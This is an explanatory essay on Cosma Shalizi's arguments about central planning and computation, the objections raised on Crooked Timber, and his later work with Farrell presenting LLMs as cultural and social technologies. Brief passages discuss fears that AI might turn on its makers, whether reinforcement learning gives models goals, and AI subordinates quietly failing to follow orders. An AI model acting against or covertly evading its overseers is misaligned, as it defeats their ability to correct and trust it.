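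### Why prices do not solve it

In the novel, Kantorovich's circle has the less centralised idea that planners would calculate only the shadow prices, set actual prices to match, and let people and firms buy and sell as they liked. Shalizi answers that, as far as anyone knows, computing the best prices is as hard as computing the best plan.

Kantorovich also tried to show that his prices were compatible with the labour theory of value, the doctrine that a good's value comes from the labour needed to make it. In a footnote, Shalizi points out that labour is special in the proof only because it comes first in the list of inputs. With another input first, the same argument would support a water or electricity theory of value. He suspects that a mathematician as good as Kantorovich knew this and included the proof as ideological cover.

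Real markets have no central computer. Shalizi cites work by the economist Rob Axtell, who showed that people trading in pairs can get within $\epsilon$ of equilibrium prices in time proportional to $n^2 \log(1/\epsilon)$, where $n$ is the number of goods. A thousand times as many goods would then take a million times as long, rather than 30 billion times as long. However, the outcome depends on who trades with whom first, and it lacks other attractive properties of the textbook equilibrium.

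The usual proofs that markets are efficient also assume that production has no increasing returns. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs fuel and a pilot however few people are on board, so the cost per passenger falls as the plane fills. Such fixed costs are very common. They make the planner's problem much harder than linear programming, with no general method for solving it, and they let successful firms become monopolies. Shalizi notes that his university owes its existence to Andrew Carnegie's skill in exploiting increasing returns in the steel industry.

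Even with unlimited computing power, someone would have to decide what the plan is for. No one can say how much each of billions of goods is worth. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but officials would then fill in the details, which also involve value judgements. People would also want to change the plan once they saw its results. Markets do provide feedback, since producers find out what sells, and Shalizi quotes Leon Trotsky in support. But markets respond only to demand with money behind it, so the whims of the rich count for more than the needs of the poor. He therefore thinks markets need a fairly equal distribution of income, though he doubts that politics will deliver both.

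Shalizi rejects both a planned economy and a free-market one. He thinks planning works inside firms because making money gives them a narrow but clear goal, and that firms will be able to plan more as computers improve. For the whole economy, he sees no choice but to have markets, bureaucracies and democratic institutions check one another, and to keep experimenting. He warns that capitalism without a plausible rival is bad even for its supporters, because the people in charge will be tempted to take more and more.

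### Objections

*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* drew 209 comments on Crooked Timber. A reader called ajay objected that a supercomputer fifty thousand times faster than a desktop could compute in a week the plan that would take the desktop a thousand years. Another, Keshav, cited a linear programming problem with a billion variables that 1,280 processors had solved in 50 minutes. Shalizi replied two weeks later that many processors help only when the problem divides into nearly separate parts. He said the researchers in Keshav's example knew the division in advance, but finding one for an economy would itself be a hard problem.

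Keshav also presented Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell's argument that modern computers make central planning feasible. They take the desired final goods as given and calculate how much of everything the economy must produce to supply them. Most products use only a few others directly, so the amount of computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of goods. If each of 12 billion goods had a hundred direct inputs, one pass through the calculation would take about 1.2 trillion steps, which ajay's desktop could perform in 12 seconds.

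Shalizi had not read Cockshott and Cottrell's book, but he had read a 1990 paper by Cockshott. He accepted that the method works, and noted that mathematicians had known similar ones since the early 19th century, but he objected that it starts after the hard part. In the factory example, it would calculate that the 6,000 diapers and 2,000 towels require 12,000 units of cotton, but not whether this was the best mix. It also assumes one fixed way of making each good. If one technique uses more cotton and another more electricity, the better choice depends on how much cotton and electricity are worth, which is the problem Kantorovich set out to solve. Shalizi called it "preposterously optimistic" to think that adding up the resources was the difficult step. He acknowledged that Cockshott had stated the full problem correctly in later papers, though without examining how long it would take to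 solve.

The economist John Quiggin, a Crooked Timber member, offered a better shortcut in the comments on *Red Plenty Coda* (Farrell, 2012). Planners could first divide resources among 1,000 industries, treating each as if it made a single product, and then plan 1,000 products within each industry. By the $n^{3.5}$ rule, this would take about 30 million times less computation than planning a million products at once. Quiggin thought the error could be kept reasonably small. Another commenter, Alex K., doubted it, because industries with fixed costs do not combine neatly into one. Quiggin thought the hardest problem for central planning, which he was not defending, was probably getting accurate information from households and firms.

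Quiggin commented on 16 June, the day after Shalizi's reply, so the reply does not address his idea. In his notebook *Planned Economies*, Shalizi now recommends a 2019 paper on a similar idea, in which Christian Kroer and colleagues simplify a large market, find the simplified market's equilibrium prices, and apply them to the original.

James Shearer, commenting below Quiggin, disputed the thousand-year figure. The formula gives an upper limit on the time for any problem of a given size, and typical problems may take far less. If the $n^{3.5}$ rule held in practice, a problem with 12,000 variables would take only a few nanoseconds, which is implausible. The simplex algorithm, an older method of linear programming, performs terribly in the worst case but usually works well. Shalizi had conceded in the essay that economic problems might have a special structure that makes them easier, and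 had asked what that structure could be. Given Shearer's objection, the thousand-year figure seems more useful as a warning about scale than as an estimate.

Faster algorithms weaken it further. The mathematician Martin Grötschel found that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold improvement. Another such improvement after 2012 would reduce Shalizi's thousand years to 12 minutes, and the six million years to about seven weeks. The independent writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that computing power has already reversed the old objection, since technology companies routinely solve planning problems with millions of variables. But Branwen does not conclude that planners can replace markets, because a company's planning software pursues targets that only approximate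 what matters, and the risk of bankruptcy corrects it when they drift too far. Branwen ends the argument by quoting Shalizi's conclusion.

These objections do little to weaken the political half of the essay, because faster computers would not show planners what people value or stop managers from lying to them. Shalizi wrote in his reply that the computational difficulties were about "scale, not principle". He also regretted not distinguishing this kind of planning from others, such as a central bank setting interest rates, which may need much less computation. Several commenters thought socialism's real weakness was innovation, because nobody can plan for products that do not exist yet. Shalizi said he had left innovation out because he did not understand it well enough.

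### Who read the blog

The best evidence about Shalizi's readers comes from people who linked to him or wrote about him. It shows what kinds of people noticed a post, but not how many read it. His manual trackbacks include only links that he found and chose to list.

The *Red Plenty* essay has 22 trackbacks, including two from Brad DeLong and others from the Marxist Louis Proyect and the libertarian Jason Kuznicki. Readers of MetaFilter, a general-interest forum, were discussing it within hours. Much of their thread, *Linear Programming Will Save Us From the Invisible Hand* (2012), debates the novel's quality, but one participant called Shalizi a better economist than most economists, and another linked to earlier MetaFilter discussions of him and Crooked Timber. MacLeod, whom Shalizi had teased in the essay, called it one of the seminar's most intriguing contributions. *O problema do cálculo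 económico numa economia planificada* (2012), a Portuguese blog post, repeated MacLeod's verdict. The essay also reached people interested in advanced AI, and one of them took it as a reason to doubt that a machine could ever work out what humanity as a whole wants.

Farrell (2020) wrote in *Five Books* that a Christmas essay by Ludwig Siegele in *The Economist* drew on the novel and the seminar, especially Shalizi's contribution.

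*The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) is less than a twentieth as long but has 25 trackbacks. They include The Daily Dish, Andrew Sullivan's popular political blog; Making Light, run by science-fiction editors; and The Duck of Minerva, written by international relations scholars. The list also includes three pages in a 2013 issue of *International Studies Quarterly*, an academic journal, an entry Shalizi marked with "[!]".

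## From the 2010 Singularity post to AI as a social technology, 2010 to 2026

Shalizi posted *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* on 28 November 2010, after a fantasy novel reminded him of a "semi-crank pet notion" he had held for years. In relativity, the past light-cone is the set of events that could have affected the present, so the title places the Singularity in history. Shalizi identifies it with the industrial revolution, or the long nineteenth century, and says it was over by the end of 1918.

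The post is a checklist of what people expect from a Singularity. The first item is exponential but unpredictable growth of technology, which makes even geniuses' long-term forecasts fail. The next three are a disorienting change in human life, the end of old limits of space and time, and the fusion of people with machines. Shalizi answers each with "Check" and gives no examples, though the railway, the telegraph and the factory fit easily.

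He spends longer on the last two items, which are vast, inhuman systems of information processing and their drive to expand. He says both already exist in markets and modern bureaucracies, and that these systems treat even the people who make them up as disposable. He chooses "drive" because "agenda" and "purpose" sound too human for systems that calculate ceaselessly but "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence".

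The items on Shalizi's list match the predicted effects of the Singularity, but none requires the predicted cause, a machine smarter than people. As Farrell recounts in *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025), the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Vinge relied on I. J. Good's argument that a machine better than people at all intellectual work, including designing machines, could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. A reader could accept every item on Shalizi's list and still expect Good's process to begin later.

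Vinge's definition was broader than the popular one, however. *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro*, Compact magazine's review of a later essay by Farrell and Shalizi, points out that Vinge described four routes to the Singularity: a computer that wakes up, networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. Shalizi's markets and bureaucracies resemble the second route, but all four lead to superhuman intelligence.

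The end date is the weakest part of the post. Shalizi gives no argument for 1918, and technology has kept growing unpredictably since.

### Shoggoths

In *Behold the AI shoggoth*, an *Economist* essay of 21 June 2023, Farrell and Shalizi applied the idea to large language models (LLMs), the statistical models of text behind services such as ChatGPT. Shoggoths are shapeless creatures in H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction that rebel against the aliens who made them. A popular internet drawing shows one hiding its tentacles and eyes behind a human mask with a smiley face attached.

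Farrell (2023) explains the drawing in *Shoggoths amongst us*, a longer version of the essay. The creature is the raw model, the mask is the further training that makes it sound like a person, and the smiley face is the reinforcement learning that discourages offensive or dangerous answers. The people who spread the drawing feared that something alien behind the mask might turn on us. Farrell misdates Shalizi's original post to 2012.

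Farrell and Shalizi reply that people have lived among shoggoths for centuries. A company that makes car batteries does not need to know how anyone mines lithium, because the price summarises what it needs to know. Officials similarly reduce complicated lives to categories on a form, and an LLM condenses a vast body of writing in a comparable way. The essay ends by recommending that people use markets, bureaucracy and democracy each to restrain the others, and asks how LLMs will change the balance. Shalizi had made a similar recommendation in his *Red Plenty* essay.

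Brad DeLong liked the essay but thought it too gloomy. In *Þe Music to þe Zombie Dance of Human Society Changes Its Key*, he writes that fear of these systems is only a third of the story, because they also make people collectively far more productive and more intelligent. Farrell replied that he and Shalizi agreed nobody could do without these systems. Another veteran blogger, Dan Davies, wrote a commentary that Shalizi called "insightful and generous" in *On Shoggothim* (2023).

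People worried about AI state their objection most clearly in the comments on *A dangerous degree of accidental intelligence*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. A reader called Seth wrote that markets and states would vanish if humanity did, whereas the AI they fear would exist independently of people. Another, Egg Syntax, agreed and compared AI to nuclear weapons, which make an interesting metaphor but are dangerous for reasons unrelated to the metaphor. A third reader replied that Farrell and Shalizi knew about the idea of an independent AI and were rejecting it.

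Seth's objection is good, and *On Shoggothim* supports it. Shalizi writes there that markets and states run on human beings, as well as ingesting the products of human intelligence. People can therefore stop a market by refusing to trade, but they cannot stop a computer that way, so the comparison with markets is weakest on the point that worries Seth.

### Library catalogues

Shalizi takes his other comparison, between LLMs and libraries, from the psychologist Alison Gopnik. She calls LLMs "cultural technologies", which change how knowledge passes between people, as writing and printing did. Shalizi thinks he coined "Gopnikism" for this view in late 2022 or early 2023. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, which he wrote with Farrell, Gopnik and James Evans, set out the view in the journal *Science* on 13 March 2025.

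They say LLMs belong to the same family as print, markets and bureaucracies, because all of them condense human knowledge so that people can do new things with it. This is a stronger claim than that AI will affect culture, as steam and electricity also did. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training. Condensing knowledge also loses information. Models do best on situations common in their training text and worst on rare or new ones, which could make culture more uniform. The authors suggest that several models with different perspectives could debate one another to counteract this.

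They also concede that an artificial system could in principle perceive the world, revise its beliefs and invent goals, since human brains do. But they say existing systems are very far from doing this, and that making LLMs larger will not be enough. One reason, Farrell writes in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, is that LLMs depend on fixed summaries of what people have written, whereas a child works out the structure of a changing world from what it observes.

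### The statistical case

Shalizi makes the argument more bluntly in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), posted on 16 April. An LLM assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word, given the tokens before it. Developers first fit the model by maximum likelihood, choosing its parameters $\theta$ to make the training text as probable as possible:

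$$\max_\theta \sum_t \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

If a phrase appears 100 times in the text, followed by "mat" 70 times and "sofa" 30 times, the best probabilities for that phrase taken alone are 0.7 and 0.3. The fitting therefore pushes the model to reproduce the frequencies in the text. A prompt $x$ then selects part of what the model has learned, because the reply $y$ is a random draw from the conditional distribution

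$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)}$$

Most prompts never appeared in the training text, so counting is not enough. The model has to treat different contexts as similar, and Shalizi says that "attention" does part of this work by kernel smoothing, the weighted averaging described in his post of February 2026. Each earlier token has a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, both lists of numbers, and the model compares the keys with a query $q$ from the current position:

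$$\sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query. Suppose there are two earlier tokens, with scores $q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}$ of 1.1 and 0. The exponentials are about 3 and 1, so the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If the values are the numbers 10 and 20, the result is 12.5.

The lecture notes *Transformers and LLM Scaling* (2024) make the link to ordinary smoothing exact in one case. The squared distance between $q$ and $k_i$ is $|q|^2 + |k_i|^2 - 2q\cdot k_i$. If all the vectors have fixed lengths, only the last term varies, and a bell curve applied to the distance gives the same weights as the formula above.

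In his notebook *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023), Shalizi calls names such as "attention" "wishful mnemonics". The computer scientist Drew McDermott used that phrase for naming part of a program after the mental ability its programmer hopes it has. Shalizi admits that his scare quotes come partly from jealousy and fear of becoming technically obsolete.

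But smoothing is only one step. The model learns its own queries, keys and values, passes the averages through a neural network, and repeats the process over many layers. Shalizi also describes LLMs as Markov chains, because the next token depends on a limited number of previous ones, and he is amazed that such models can do so much. They cannot learn some patterns exactly, but this limit is so loose that knowing a model is a Markov chain helps little in judging what it can do. With 50,000 possible tokens and a window of 1,000, there are about $10^{4{,}699}$ possible contexts.

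Shalizi taught this material in autumn 2025 in a new course, "Statistical Principles of Generative AI". In his announcement, he promised a "stodgy, even resentful, focus on old ideas". The tentative outline began with data compression and simple Markov models, well before transformers, the design behind current LLMs. The Carnegie Mellon University course page also includes the question of whether generative AI is a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) or a cultural technology.

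### Three growth curves

In a footnote to the card-catalogue post, Shalizi mocks people who assume that anything which keeps increasing must go to infinity, or even get there in finite time. Three functions show the mistake:

$$f(t) = 2 - e^{-t}, \qquad g(t) = e^{t}, \qquad h(t) = \frac{1}{1-t}$$

All three equal 1 at time 0 and initially grow at the same rate. At $t = 0.1$ they are 1.10, 1.11 and 1.11. By $t = 0.9$ they have reached 1.59, 2.46 and 10. The first never passes 2. The second grows without limit but is finite at every moment, and the third becomes infinite at $t = 1$.

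The three curves differ in how their growth depends on their current size. The first slows as it nears its ceiling, the second grows in proportion to its size, and the third grows in proportion to the square of its size. Nobody can tell from a short stretch of rising data which kind of curve it belongs to.

This is a fair criticism of forecasts that merely extend a line on a chart. It is weaker against Good, who proposed a mechanism by which progress might speed itself up. AI could also be dangerous without becoming infinitely capable, if the limit on its abilities were far above human level.

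### Mechanised tradition

Shalizi also uses a distinction between intelligence and intellect from *The House of Intellect*, a 1959 book by the historian Jacques Barzun. Intelligence belongs to a person and dies with them, while intellect is intelligence that a society has stored in shared forms. Millions of people can learn the alphabet, for example, though they could never have invented it. Shalizi thinks LLMs give people access to intellect.

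He expanded on this at New York University on 10 March 2026. In his slides, *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, he argues that LLMs work by learning formulas, and that this is fine because much of human culture, from oral epics to scientific papers, is formulaic too. He treats formulas as traditions, which makes generative AI mechanised tradition. People usually absorb a tradition by practising it, often through dull work such as stretching canvases as an apprentice. Shalizi calls the technology "incredible, and perhaps a disaster", and does not know what will happen to that process when a machine supplies the results.

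The computer scientist Ben Recht, who was there, said mechanised tradition was the version of the argument that resonated most with him. In *Cosma Shalizi Is Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026), he illustrates it with an experiment by Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin. They asked 186 people to compare translated passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercices de style*, which retells one story in 99 styles, with AI versions in the same styles. People chose the AI version 55% of the time without labels, 48% with correct labels, and 62% when the labels were swapped so that the AI version was presented as human. The results fit Shalizi's claim that LLMs capture the outward forms of a tradition, though Recht has little faith in survey experiments.

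DeLong reposted the slides with eight additions in *CROSSPOST* (2026). The most useful is about choosing which earlier thinker or model to follow, which is often the hardest part of thinking and which Shalizi mostly leaves aside. DeLong believes LLMs have an advantage in making this choice because they can pick up on cues as Clever Hans did, but millions of times a second. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' reactions.

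### A Singularity without an end

Farrell and Shalizi combined the two lines of argument in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. beSpacific's notice, *AI as Social Technology* (2026), dates the essay to 11 May. The 2010 post had said that the Singularity "was over" by 1918, but the *Economist* essay said only that it had begun at least two centuries earlier. In 2025 Farrell told readers to drop the 1918 claim and described a "Slow Singularity" still under way. The Knight essay presents AI as a further stage of this long industrial revolution.

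The change fits history better, but it makes the claim harder to refute. If AI surpasses people, that can count as another stage of the industrial revolution, which otherwise continues. Shalizi had spent years criticising evidence that would look the same whether a claim was true or false.

The essay is more useful as a way of studying institutions. Farrell and Shalizi start from simplified representations they call "coarse-grainings". In nineteenth-century Chicago, standard grades let people trade grain without inspecting it. But the owners of grain elevators could mix good grain with bad until the mixture just qualified for a higher grade, at the expense of the farmers who had sold it to them. Farrell and Shalizi expect AI summaries to create winners and losers too, perhaps in ways the losers find hard to describe. For example, officials who use an LLM to summarise public comments may miss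 the unusual comment that would have taught them the most.

They also reject the idea that AGI could replace bureaucracy by carrying out a leader's orders perfectly. They argue, as the *Red Plenty* essay does, that the hard part is deciding what to aim for, because officials constantly weigh goals that have no common measure, such as stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help.

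Compact's review, which RealClearBooks listed on 1 June as *Reification & Consciousness of the Tech Bro* (2026), agrees with the essay but says it does not explain why the Singularity myth survives. Compact's Marxist explanation is that people mistake a relation among human beings for an independent thing with power over them. Shalizi had made a similar point jokingly in his March slides, under the heading "Making this sound like *Capital*". Compact's explanation may account for the belief's appeal in Silicon Valley, but it does not show that the belief is false.

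### Goals and reasoning

*On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* claims that LLMs do not reason or plan, and do not have goals even in the way that a thermostat does. Shalizi argues that telling an LLM to act as an agent only makes it produce the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent. He compares fear of uncontrollable AI to having nightmares about library card catalogues going feral.

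His statistics do not establish this. A chess program that picks randomly among good moves also has a conditional distribution of outputs given inputs, yet it plays to win. The argument depends on his other premise, that fitting makes the model reproduce its training text. This describes the first stage of training, but developers then use reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In its simplest form, the aim is to maximise the expected score $r$:

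$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

If only 5% of a model's first answers to some kind of problem are right, this training can make most of its answers right, however rare right answers were in the original text. Shalizi acknowledges in a footnote that such methods teach a model a different distribution, but he does not reconsider what he says about goals.

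In another footnote, Shalizi jokes that an LLM might have a goal after all, which is to reach a fixed long-run distribution of text. If a Markov chain of this kind is left running, the influence of its prompt fades and it settles into that distribution, with each new token bringing it a little closer on average. He adds that this is not what people have in mind.

In the Knight essay, he and Farrell argue that LLMs are not optimisers, even though optimisers adjust their parameters during training. The distinction is sound, because training that rewards a result need not produce a model that seeks it. But it can, just as natural selection, which has no aims, produced animals that hunt for food. Researchers therefore need to experiment on a particular model to learn whether it has goals, because its origin as a fitted distribution of text does not settle the question.

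The argument about reasoning has a similar gap. In the March slides that DeLong reposted, Shalizi notes that transformers often learn shortcuts that work very badly on material unlike their training data. This shows how some models fail, but not that no model reasons. He also writes that generative AI is not "original, creative, problem-solving intelligence". One test is to set problems whose answers nobody has written down, so that a model cannot simply retrieve them. If a model solves one, it has solved an original problem, and his claim can at most be about how the machine works inside.

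None of this affects the claim that LLMs connect their users with the people who wrote the training text. The argument about bureaucracy also stands, because a machine that reasons well still cannot determine how much one public goal is worth compared with another. It is a mistake to treat "agent" and "social technology" as alternatives, since a company is a social technology that also pursues profit. Farrell and Shalizi's approach may become more useful if AI systems have their own goals, because social scientists have long studied subordinates who quietly fail to do what they are told.
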